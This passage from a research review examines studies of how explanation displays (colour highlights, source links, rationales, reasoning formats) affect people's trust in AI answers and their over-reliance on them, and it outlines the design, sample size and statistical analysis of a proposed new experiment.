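The highlights in the fake-review study marked words that had influenced an AI. Designers can also colour an AI's answer to show how likely each part is to be true, or link each statement to the evidence for it. Researchers often judge these displays by how much people say they trust the AI. In one study, scientists trusted an AI less when the display linked its claims to evidence, but they didn't edit its text more. In another, people using such a display checked an AI's work faster and felt surer of their answers, but they weren't significantly more accurate.

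### Colouring each part of an answer

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to show factuality scores, which estimate how well each part of an answer agrees with a trusted source. One design coloured every part of the answer on a scale from red (likely false) to green (likely true). Another coloured only the parts with low scores, and a third added the score as a number with a coloured underline. Each design had two versions, one scoring whole phrases and the other single terms.

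Two experiments each had 104 participants, all IBM employees. In the first, everyone read the same answer about Beyoncé's films, and roughly half of the answer was wrong. In the second, participants read an answer to either a medical or a human resources question, which the researchers had edited to add errors. Participants always rated the plain answer first and then the six coloured versions. The ratings below are averages on seven-point scales.

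| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, plain answer | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| Trust, six coloured versions | 3.21 to 3.62 | 2.94 to 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, plain answer | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Ease of checking, six coloured versions | 4.32 to 4.88 | 3.57 to 5.03 |

Every version raised trust significantly, except the one with numbers on single terms in the second experiment. People preferred the version that coloured every phrase. Do and colleagues also say that this version made answers easier to check, but only the first experiment supports this. In the second, the difference from the plain answer could easily be chance (p = .27), and numbers on single terms made checking feel harder.

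The fixed order weakens the results on trust. Before participants saw any colours, they had read the answer and its source, and the researchers had told them about a new feature that compares the two. Either could have changed their ratings. Counterbalancing would not have solved the problem, because people who had seen the errors marked in red would remember them.

Higher trust may be reasonable even though the answer was half wrong. Participants were asked "how much do you trust the AI system that generated the response?", and a system that marks its own errors may deserve more trust than one that doesn't. They could have been rating the text, the model that wrote it or the whole system with its colours.

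Do and colleagues suggest that the colours helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. In the first experiment, the 17 people who had thought the plain answer fairly accurate lost trust when they saw the colours, while the other 87 gained it. The second experiment had the same pattern. Some of this change would happen even with useless colours, because of regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little each time, so those chosen for high first ratings will usually give lower ones the second time, and those chosen for low ratings will usually give higher ones.

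### Marking errors or removing them

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) avoided the order problem by showing each person only one display. Their 148 participants, also IBM employees, each read four AI-written biographies of people they had mostly never heard of. On average, 43 percent of the facts in a biography were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

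| Display | Trust (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Right facts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts replaced with vague ones | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the AI significantly more when the display removed the wrong facts or made them vague than with any of the other three displays. Highlighting the wrong facts made almost no difference to trust, but with fewer than 30 people in each of these groups, a rough 95 percent interval for the effect runs from a half-point drop to a half-point rise. This is mostly compatible with the earlier experiments, in which marking only the doubtful parts raised trust by the equivalent of 0.3 to 0.6 points on this scale.

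The displays that hid errors also made the answer more accurate, because human annotators had already labelled every fact and the researchers could remove exactly the wrong ones. The rise in trust shows that people responded to this more accurate text. A real system would sometimes hide true facts and leave false ones in place, and readers would have no way to notice what was missing.

The judgement scores are hard to compare for a similar reason. Do and Geyer count accepting a false statement as over-compliance. The plain answer left the false statement in the biography, where it could mislead people, but when the display had removed it, they had nothing false to accept.

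The group with orange highlights did worst, even though the display marked the false facts for them. They did significantly worse than the two groups whose displays hid the errors, but the 12-point gap in correct judgements between them and the group with the plain answer could be chance. Some may have mistaken the orange for ordinary emphasis. They also opened Wikipedia least often, perhaps because they let the highlights replace their own checking, but the differences between groups in opening the link could also be chance (p = .20).

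### What trust questions ask

A single question about trust is quick enough to ask after every answer, but one person may be thinking of the AI's competence and another of its honesty, and researchers can't tell which from the ratings. They try to separate these qualities by using questionnaires with several items. Do and Geyer used six items to measure trust belief, which covered the system's ability, benevolence (whether it seems to serve the user's interests) and integrity. Four more items measured trust intention, the wish to use the system.

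Belief and intention can differ, since someone may think a system is honest and capable but have no use for it. In this study, both were highest with the two displays that hid errors, but only belief differed significantly between displays. The paper reports p = .05 for intention, although the test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about .08.

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale agree with each other, was .84 for trust belief, a good score. But this only shows that the items measure something in common, which could be a general liking for the display, as it probably was in the fake-review study.

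### PaperTrail: less trust, the same edits

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) measured both trust and behaviour. They asked 26 researchers at NASA to improve two AI-written drafts, each around 300 words, about four papers on Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against imagined reviewers. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers as they worked.

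They used PaperTrail for one draft. It splits both the chatbot's answers and the papers into individual claims, then shows relevant claims from the papers in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out. For the other draft, they used an interface like those of commercial chatbots, where clicking a sentence brings up the source passage. The researchers varied which interface came first.

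| | Source passages | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Clicks on evidence features | 8.3 | 12.5 | .137 |

The reliance score measures how little people changed the draft:

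reliance = 1 − (word changes needed to turn the draft into the final text ÷ words in the longer of the two)

It ignores very common words and differences in word endings. A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing of substance.

This measures editing well but over-reliance poorly. Suppose a draft has 200 words that count towards the score. Someone who corrects the one false number in it scores 0.995, almost the same as the 1 scored by someone who never checked the draft, or who checked it carefully and found nothing wrong. Someone who rewrites half the draft for style but leaves the false number in scores about 0.5. The study did not count the errors in the drafts or how many of them participants fixed, so nobody can tell whether more editing would have been better.

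The finding of no difference is also imprecise. If a person's two reliance scores were unrelated, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.13 lower with PaperTrail to 0.17 higher, and it would be somewhat narrower if they were related. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, some because they had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the interface. Those people may have relied on the drafts most.

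Martin-Boyle and colleagues interpret the fall in trust as healthy caution. That may be right, but people also found PaperTrail harder to use, and those who rated an interface as less usable tended to trust the AI less (correlations of .73 and .74). Although the trust items asked only about the AI, a participant annoyed by a cluttered screen may have rated the AI lower because of it. The researchers had also dropped the one item that asks directly about caution, "I am wary of the AI", because reverse-scored items tend to make this scale less consistent.

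Time pressure probably explains part of the gap between trust and editing. The researchers advised people to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the chatbot was slow. One participant "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This fits the cost-benefit account from the maze studies.

With source passages, people who trusted the AI more also edited less (a correlation of .57), while with PaperTrail the correlation was close to zero (.06). The researchers suggest that PaperTrail separated trust from reliance. With 26 people, the difference between those correlations is borderline significant, and it is one of dozens the paper reports.

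### HANSEL: faster checks and more confidence

Web agents are AI systems that search and act on websites for a user, and their mistakes can be hard to see in the final answer. For example, one agent, asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, searched in Highland Park instead. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built an interface that picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters. It highlights the relevant parts, and the user can correct a mistake, such as the wrong city, directly on the page.

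Red means different things in different tools, so someone who uses several of them could easily misread one. In HANSEL, red highlights mean "look here". Red meant "likely false" in the study of factuality scores, "left out" in PaperTrail and "contradicts the answer" in the experiment with red and green evidence marks.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that gave the answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces included a log of the agent's steps. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had up to five minutes to submit the correct answer.

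| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on tasks completed correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort on tasks completed correctly (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence in the submitted answer (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Right submissions when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right submissions when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were significant, but the difference in accuracy, four submissions out of 112, was not (p = .29). For the agent's wrong answers alone, a rough interval runs from 18 points worse with HANSEL to 32 points better, so the study can't show that the interface is safe when the agent makes mistakes.

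Confidence rose by more than a point without clear evidence that people had become more accurate. Zhang, Hwang and Nam noticed that some participants accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had taken them correctly. The researchers were present during the sessions and had asked for correct answers, so people probably checked more carefully than they would at home.

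The effort ratings include only the tasks that people got right. This can make an interface look better than it should in the comparison, which leaves out people who accept a wrong answer with hardly any effort. The researchers repeated the time analysis on all 112 tasks and found nearly the same saving, about 45 seconds, but they report no such check for effort.

### Effort, time and clicks

Researchers usually measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index, whose six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues left out physical demand and averaged the other five. An average can hide changes that cancel out, such as when a display demands more thought but causes less frustration. The performance scale needs particular care because a display that hides an AI's mistakes can make people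 feel successful and so lower their workload score.

The two interfaces in PaperTrail may have differed in difficulty despite their nearly identical workload scores. People who stop after about 20 minutes may put in the same effort with either interface but get less done with the harder one. HANSEL's participants worked until they had an answer, so a harder interface could increase both their time and their effort.

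A longer time can reflect difficulty, care or both. When given source links, HANSEL's participants often opened a browser and repeated the agent's search themselves. This independent check was a good use of time, except for the part they wasted setting the same filters again.

Decision time is easier to interpret alongside the number of errors people catch. Students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment decided faster with highlights but missed more errors, so at least some of the time they saved would have gone to useful checking. If people take longer and catch more errors, they probably spent the extra time checking carefully. If they catch no more, the display may be hard to use, or they may be trying hard without a good way to check. Johnson's participants under high stakes took longer and still accepted more wrong advice.

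Clicks are just as ambiguous. Participants clicked more in PaperTrail, which could mean that they explored the evidence, got lost, or needed three clicks for something that took one in the other interface. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also make this point. However, they call the difference "marginally significant", and its p-value of .137 isn't close to the usual threshold. A lack of clicks is also ambiguous, because people can read evidence already on the screen without clicking on it.

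The order of people's actions is more informative than a count of them. For HANSEL, two researchers watched the screen recordings and coded each move between the answer, the evidence, the agent's log and an outside browser. People never left the interface in half of the tasks they completed correctly with HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 with source links. The recordings also showed participants going back to the log between visits to a website and copying the agent's steps one by one, which would have appeared in a click count only as a lot of activity.

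### Preferred formats and caught errors

Written reasoning can also take different forms, and people may not prefer the one that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants:

- an answer with almost no reasoning
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- step-by-step reasoning with a score for how many of the model's attempts agreed
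- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems solved in order
- a general template applied to the case

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote all the reasoning. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. The researchers kept only the 27 problems that the model had solved correctly in every format, so that no format would look better because its answers were more accurate. They then planted a single error in some of the reasoning, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants had to find the faulty step and say what kind of error it was.

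Participants preferred the formats with a plan or a series of smaller problems, but they found more errors with plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms, in which people saw an error in correct reasoning. If one format had both effects, general suspicion can't be the reason, since more suspicious readers would also find more real errors. The extra structure may make the steps harder to follow, even if it looks clear.

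The planted errors are a weak point in the comparison. Six problems had an error in all six formats, but three factual questions had one only in the template format and the series of smaller problems. Those two formats therefore had nine faulty examples and the other four had six, so the overall averages don't compare the formats on the same problems. For this reason, Lim and colleagues also give results for each type of problem. Even on the same problem, a planted error may be easier to see in one format than in another.

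Lim and colleagues also warn that people trusted the preferred formats highly but were unwilling to check them. Trusting without checking is reasonable when the reasoning is correct, but dangerous when it contains an error.

### When less trust is a good result

Do and Geyer treat a rise in trust as a success for their displays, while Martin-Boyle and colleagues treat a fall as a success for theirs. Either interpretation could be right, but an average trust rating can't show whether it is, because there is no correct score out of 7 for an AI that is right 70 percent of the time.

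One solution is to measure trust with a question that has a right answer, such as how many of the AI's next 20 answers will be correct. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the accurate estimate is 14. People who expect 18 trust it too much. A display that lowers their estimate to 14 corrects this, but one that lowers it to 8 makes them trust the AI too little.

People can also get the overall level right while trusting the wrong answers as much as the right ones. To test this, researchers need a trust rating for each answer. These invented averages come from a study in which half of the AI's answers are right:

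| Display | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Display A | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Display B | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

Both displays lower average trust by the same amount, but display A makes people more suspicious in general, while display B lowers trust mostly where the AI is wrong. The gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers is 0.2 points for display A and 1.8 for display B. PaperTrail's participants rated their trust once per interface, after finishing the task, so their ratings can't show whether the fall in trust was general or mostly limited to wrong answers.

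Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a similar test with 5,151 US adults. Each saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were correct and others incorrect, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most answers came with an indicator, such as a confidence label, a percentage or icons for sources. Participants rated how much they would trust the chatbot's responses, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

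Before people learned whether the chatbot's answer was right, they trusted the chatbot only slightly more if it was (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations). Given one person who had seen a right answer and one who had seen a wrong one, the first would have the higher trust about 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, the difference was 1.9 standard deviations, and the first person would have the higher trust about 91 percent of the time. The second rating is a useful check on the question itself, because it shows that people use the scale to separate good answers from bad ones once they know which is which.

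The indicators had very small effects on the first trust rating and no significant effect on the second. Indicators could still help people trust right answers more than wrong ones, because this result doesn't rule that out. The example materials pair high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the confidence indicators probably gave people no information about which answers to trust. In interviews before the experiment, people also disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source.

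*Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, also found that trust did not always match answer quality. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

Trust may not change what people do, even if it tracks accuracy perfectly. Someone could rate their trust in a wrong answer at 3.6 and a right one at 5.4 and still accept both, because rejecting an answer means having to find a better one. Lower trust is clearly a good result only if people also accept fewer wrong answers, without rejecting so many more right ones that their decisions get worse overall.

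## Planning a new test and avoiding known errors

The main studies of these formats differ in so many ways that nobody can rank the formats by comparing their results.

| Study | Task | Conditions | Sample | AI wrong | Outcomes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Judge tutors' praise | No AI; label alone; label with rationale, highlights or both | 95, each in all five | 20% | Reliance, accuracy, time | Rationales raised over-reliance by 6 points; highlights had no significant effect |
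| Vasconcelos et al., first two studies | Find the exit of a maze | Answer alone; highlighted path; written directions | 510 | 20% | Over-reliance | In hard mazes, over-reliance was about 27% with the path and 67% with the answer alone |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Check written reasoning | Plain or highlighted reasoning | 63 | 50% | Accuracy, time | Highlights saved time, but over-reliance was 45% instead of 28% |
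| Chu and colleagues | Choose which statements to cite | No marks; green; green and red | 30, each in all three | 57% of statements had a conflict | Accuracy, time | People left out 52% of conflicted statements with red marks and 23% with green alone |
| Jain and colleagues | Fact-check sentences | No AI; nine displays of evidence, reasoning and judgment | About 72 per condition | 40% | Accuracy | The full display did harm when the AI was wrong; evidence alone did not measurably |
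| Kayser and colleagues | Read chest X-rays | Advice alone; with text, heat map or both | 85, each in all four | 30% | Accuracy, preference | With wrong advice, text alone did worse than text with a map |
| Naveed and colleagues | Compare explanations of fake reviews | Text and highlights side by side | 166 | 0% | Ratings | People preferred text on every scale |
| Do and Geyer | Check facts in biographies | Plain; errors marked; right facts marked; errors hidden in two ways | 148 | 43% of facts | Trust, accuracy | Trust rose when the display hid errors |
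| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Edit AI drafts | Source passages or linked claims | 26, each in both | Not counted | Trust, edits | Linked claims lowered trust but not reliance |
| Zhang, Hwang and Nam | Check a web agent's answers | Source links or highlighted pages | 14, each in both | 50% | Time, effort, accuracy | People were faster and surer, but not significantly more accurate |

Six of the ten samples had fewer than 100 people. Only the studies of praise and X-rays crossed text with visual marks in a 2 x 2 design, and only Chen and Jain and their colleagues had people do the task without AI. A new experiment could do both and recruit enough people to give a clear answer.

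### The design

Suppose participants do the task from the Alder Bridge example, deciding whether a short document supports a claim. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of five groups. Four groups form the 2 x 2 design: they see the AI's answer alone, with a rationale, with highlights, or with both. The fifth group works without AI, which shows how many mistakes people make on their own. Each participant judges 20 claims in random order, 4 of which the AI answers incorrectly.

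The rationale and the highlights should have the same content. Here the rationale would say only that the council closed the bridge for repairs in March 2021, and a version that adds a conclusion would be a separate condition. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) matched content this way by presenting the facts that had influenced a prediction as highlights in a table, as a bar chart or as text.

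The wrong answers should be real mistakes by a model, shown with the explanations it produced for them. Researchers should also check that the highlights mark something when the AI is wrong, which may not have happened in the praise study. All groups need to see the same claims with the same AI answers, or an easier set of claims could make one format look better.

Participants see the AI's answer without first giving their own. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up, so asking for a first answer may itself reduce reliance on the AI.

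Before collecting data, the researchers register one primary outcome, the difference in over-reliance between the rationale group and the label-only group. Under-reliance, accuracy, time, effort and trust are secondary outcomes. The researchers also register their rules for excluding participants, since it is easy to find a reason to drop people after seeing the results.

Separate highlight colours for support and contradiction belong in a later experiment. Colour can't be a full third factor in this one, because a group without highlights has nothing to colour. The later experiment could highlight the same passages for all participants, using one colour for half of them and two for the rest, and again vary whether they see a rationale.

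### The number of participants

Suppose 65 percent of people's decisions on wrong AI answers are to accept them when they see the label alone, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75 percent. They choose the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, which means that if the true rates are 65 and 75 percent, four out of five such experiments would find a significant difference. If every decision came from a different person, each group would need:

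(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.75 − 0.65)² = about 326 decisions

A difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level. Adding 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of reaching significance if the true difference is the expected size. The middle part is the variance of a yes-or-no decision in each group. The last part is the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

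But each person makes four of these decisions, and someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is 0 if people's decisions are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. The required number of decisions grows by:

1 + (wrong AI answers per person − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each person sees four wrong answers and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs about 522 decisions instead of 326, or 131 people making four decisions each.

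The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, but probably a cautious one. By a rough calculation, the spread of individual scores that Chen and colleagues report implies a correlation of at most about 0.16 for every combination of participant group and interface, and close to zero for several. If the correlation is 0.05, 94 people per group would be enough.

Showing each person more errors helps less than one might expect:

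| Wrong AI answers per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 326 |
| 4 | 131 |
| 8 | 98 |
| 20 | 79 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the test needs at least about 65 people regardless of the number of errors per person, because more decisions from the same people can't show how other people behave.

The whole experiment would need 655 participants, 524 of them in the 2 x 2. If highlights don't change the effect of rationales, researchers can combine the groups and compare all 262 people who saw a rationale with the 262 who didn't, which would give 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 7 points. The interaction is much harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, each with its own error. For the same power, the effect of a rationale would have to differ by about 14 points with and without highlights. If a study of this size found no interaction, it would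 therefore rule out only a large one.

Even 655 people may be too few to detect the effect of rationales on over-reliance. In the praise study, rationales raised over-reliance by about 6 percentage points, and detecting a rise from 71 to 77 percent between two groups takes about 335 people in each. The praise study's estimate was slightly more precise with only 95 participants because each of them used every interface. Researchers who can recruit only a few dozen specialists will probably also need each person to use every format, despite the risk that using one format will affect how people respond to the next.

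The formula also ignores differences between claims. A rationale may be convincing for one wrong answer and unconvincing for another. If everyone sees the same four errors, the experiment mostly measures responses to those four, however many people take part. Researchers would do better to draw each person's errors from a pool of perhaps 40 and to estimate power by simulation. For the simulation, they generate artificial data with plausible differences between people and claims, run the planned analysis on it, and repeat this a few thousand times to count how often the analysis detects the effect.

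A simulation can give a misleading sample size if it assumes an unrealistic effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* ran 2,000 simulations for each sample size and concluded that it needed 1,500 items to detect the benefit of combining human and AI answers. It took the expected benefit, 0.413 in log-odds, from the statistical model in an earlier study by Jain and colleagues. If all items are equally hard, which was one of the simulated settings, this benefit would raise accuracy from the AI's 87.7 percent to 91.5 percent. The earlier study had found a rise to only 89.3 percent. Models that allow for differences between items tend to give larger log-odds than the raw percentages do, so planning from the percentages is safer. The benefit in the new study was 0.4 percentage points, and the study's estimated power to detect it was 5.4 percent.

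### Analysing the decisions

Averaging each person's four decisions into one score throws away information about which claims they got wrong. A mixed-effects logistic model uses every decision. For the wrong AI answers, it could be:

log-odds of accepting = baseline + rationale + highlights + (rationale × highlights) + person + claim

The primary comparison is the rationale term, which is the effect of showing a rationale with the label rather than the label alone. The person term accounts for some people accepting more answers than others, and the claim term accounts for some errors being harder to spot. The model can also let the effect of a rationale vary from claim to claim. Spillner and colleagues used this kind of model to study when people changed their minds.

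To test whether a format helps people tell right AI answers from wrong ones or only makes them accept more answers overall, researchers include cases where the AI is right in the statistical model. They also add a term for whether the AI is right and an interaction between that term and the format. If a rationale helps people tell the difference, it should raise acceptance more for right answers than for wrong ones.

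In the data from Chen and colleagues, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 70.8 to 77.4 percent with a rationale, and acceptance of right answers rose from 83.0 to 86.5 percent. The rise for wrong answers was nearly twice as large in percentage points, but the rises were closer in log-odds, at 0.35 for wrong answers and 0.27 for right ones. That is close to what one would expect if rationales made people more willing to accept any answer. Because the scale can change the interpretation, researchers should choose it in advance and report the percentages in either case.

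Raw percentages also help to catch problems in a statistical model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI alone was right on 37.7 percent of the hardest items and people working alone on 28.4 percent, so the AI's odds of being right were about 1.5 times as high. The mixed-effects model gave an odds ratio of 1.03. The paper doesn't explain why the two ratios differ, and a reader who saw only the model's result would conclude that people and the AI did equally well.

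Secondary outcomes need a correction for multiple comparisons. With nine independent tests at the .05 level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 37 percent. The Holm method, which Chu and colleagues used, orders the p-values from smallest to largest. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is not below .05. A single primary comparison doesn't need this correction, which is a good reason to have only one.

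Researchers need an equivalence test to show that highlights are harmless. If the limit is 5 points of extra over-reliance, they calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the effect of highlights and call highlights acceptable only if the whole interval lies below 5. The full test also requires the interval to lie above −5, but researchers concerned only about harm can omit that requirement.

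In the praise study, the 90 percent interval for highlights runs from about −1.4 to 3.6 points. This result would have passed the test with a limit of 5 points but failed with a limit of 3, so choosing the limit after seeing the data would make the test worthless. If highlights truly have no effect, the new experiment could rule out a rise of about 6 points by combining groups. Ruling out a rise of 5 points would take about 208 people in each of the four groups instead of 131.

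### One task is not enough

A well-run experiment can produce a result that holds only for the task it tested. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested AI rationales on two tasks and got quite different results. One task used puzzles with a missing panel in a grid of shapes, and the other used logic questions like those on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The AI was wrong on 40 percent of the items in both tasks, and each condition had 20 people.

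| What people saw | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on law-exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| With an AI rationale | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| With a heat map | 55.0% | Not tested |
| With an expert's rationale | Not tested | 55.5% |

On the law-exam questions, people with AI rationales did far better than any other group and beat the AI's score of 60 percent. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only the AI's answer. On the puzzles, people with rationales did so only 16.2 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any group. Someone who ran only one of these experiments could have concluded that rationales help people catch the AI's errors or that they make errors harder to catch, depending on the task.

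Cohen and colleagues suggest that words help with verbal problems but hinder people on visual ones, because people have to translate the sentences back into shapes. That may be right, but the two experiments differ in other ways. For the law-exam questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a short comment on each of the four answer choices and showed its output unedited. Readers could therefore compare the case for each option instead of seeing only an argument for the AI's answer. The puzzle rationales came from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

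The puzzle results have a more serious problem because differences between the AI conditions could come from the puzzles or from the kinds of mistakes the models made. The researchers chose ten puzzles separately for each AI condition so that the AI would get six right, and they used different models to supply the answers. People shown rationales saw Claude's answers, people shown heat maps or probabilities saw answers from an image-based model, and people shown only the answer saw a mixture.

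The sample is also small, with only 80 decisions per group on wrong AI answers. If the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the 20-point gain in catching errors on the law-exam questions has a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 39 points. The reported test doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because in both experiments the paper gives the same test statistic for catching errors as for overall accuracy. Two different outcomes would hardly ever produce the same value, so at least one is probably a mistake. The gain in overall accuracy is large enough to be convincing by itself.

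In an earlier experiment with 27 people, the researchers showed the AI's answer and then its explanation for each puzzle. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation. Showing them separately is a good way to distinguish their effects, but the design needs a control group that gets a last chance to revise without an explanation, because people might feel surer simply from thinking about a puzzle for longer.

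A study with two tasks can show that results don't always carry over from one task to another, but not why. To find out why, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by using the same models and the same style of rationale on several verbal and several visual tasks. A team that can test only one task should choose the one its system will perform.

### When people don't read the explanation

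Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. In one round, they hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside an AI explanation. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent failed this one.

The participants who failed the hidden check were not all careless. The check came on the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them. Throughout the study, people took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people took longer on harder cases.

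Explanations can still influence people who barely read them. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants' odds of switching to its answer were about 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. The odds were 1.5 times as high with highlights, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants without AI experience who saw the text hardly distinguished between good and bad advice, switching 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong.

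The difference between text and highlights is imperfect evidence against text, because some of it could come from changes between the study's two rounds. The content was the same in all three formats, but the researchers tested highlights in the first round and added text and charts in the second, with new participants and a different AI. They wrote the AI's suggestions themselves in the first round and used a real model in the second.

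Researchers should record how long each explanation is on screen and ask participants to recall its content, but only after the last few claims, because asking after every claim would make people read more closely than they normally do. The main analysis should include people who skip the explanations. If more people skip a long rationale than a short highlight, dropping them would leave more diligent readers in the rationale group than in the highlight group and make the comparison unfair. Designers also need to know how explanations affect all their users, including those who skip them.

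### Stand-in tasks and invented errors

Asking people to predict an AI's answers can test understanding, but it is only a proxy for making decisions with the AI's help. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two kinds of task in 2020. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, neither results on proxy tasks nor people's own ratings predicted results on real decisions.

Error rates are often artificial as well. In the student study, simple models predicted dropout with more than 95 percent accuracy, which would have left too few mistakes to analyse. The researchers therefore limited the AI's accuracy to 73 percent, first by scripting its suggestions and later by restricting the model's training. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. Simulation gives researchers control over the errors, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those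 a good model makes.

Testing with a realistic error rate requires more participants or more claims per person. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, each person who judges 20 claims sees one error, and each group needs 326 people instead of 131. Keeping four errors per person would require 80 claims, or about an hour's work at the speed of Nguyen's students with highlights. A study that uses a higher error rate for convenience should at least report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, so that readers can work out the result for other error rates.

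Novelty could also distort the results. People may look closely at coloured text at first and ignore it a month later, or they may stop checking an AI carefully once it has often been right. Few researchers have looked for such changes, and Raees and Papangelis call the development of reliance over time under-explored. The praise study lasted 100 items, and most participants in these experiments saw far fewer. Researchers can compare a format's effect on the first and last claims, but a second session some weeks later would be a much better test.

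### Who takes part online

Of the 22 studies in the same review, 20 used participants with no special knowledge of the task. Such participants are suitable for testing a tool that checks everyday claims, but not one meant for lawyers or radiologists.

Some online participants also use a chatbot for help. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a privacy survey with 250 people in summer 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, mainly copying and pasting, in the written answers. They found such signs in under 10 percent of participants on Prolific and over 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used AI, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be a detection error.

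Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had better evidence for Prolific. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 of their study submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1 percent of the submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of those. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services. AI use was also more common in studies that took longer or paid more, so it is probably more likely in an hour of careful document checking than in the average survey.

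In a study of reliance, outside help would mostly hide the effect of explanation format. Participants who paste the document into a good chatbot will usually learn that the AI's answer is wrong, whichever format they saw. If 1 percent of participants do this, a 10-point difference between formats shrinks to 9.9 points. If 80 percent do, it shrinks to 2 points, and the study would need about 25 times as many people to detect it.

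Recording keystrokes, as Xu and Malkin recommend, works for written answers but would reveal little in an experiment where people only click "accept" or "reject". More than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers can instead record when people leave the page and compare how often this happens across groups. They should also ask people not to use other AI tools. When Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific users, none showed signs of using AI, although with so few people that could be chance. The threat of losing payment is a weak deterrent, since in the ChatGPT histories, researchers approved all 60 assisted submissions for studies that had clearly forbidden AI and had made a decision on payment.

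### Red and green

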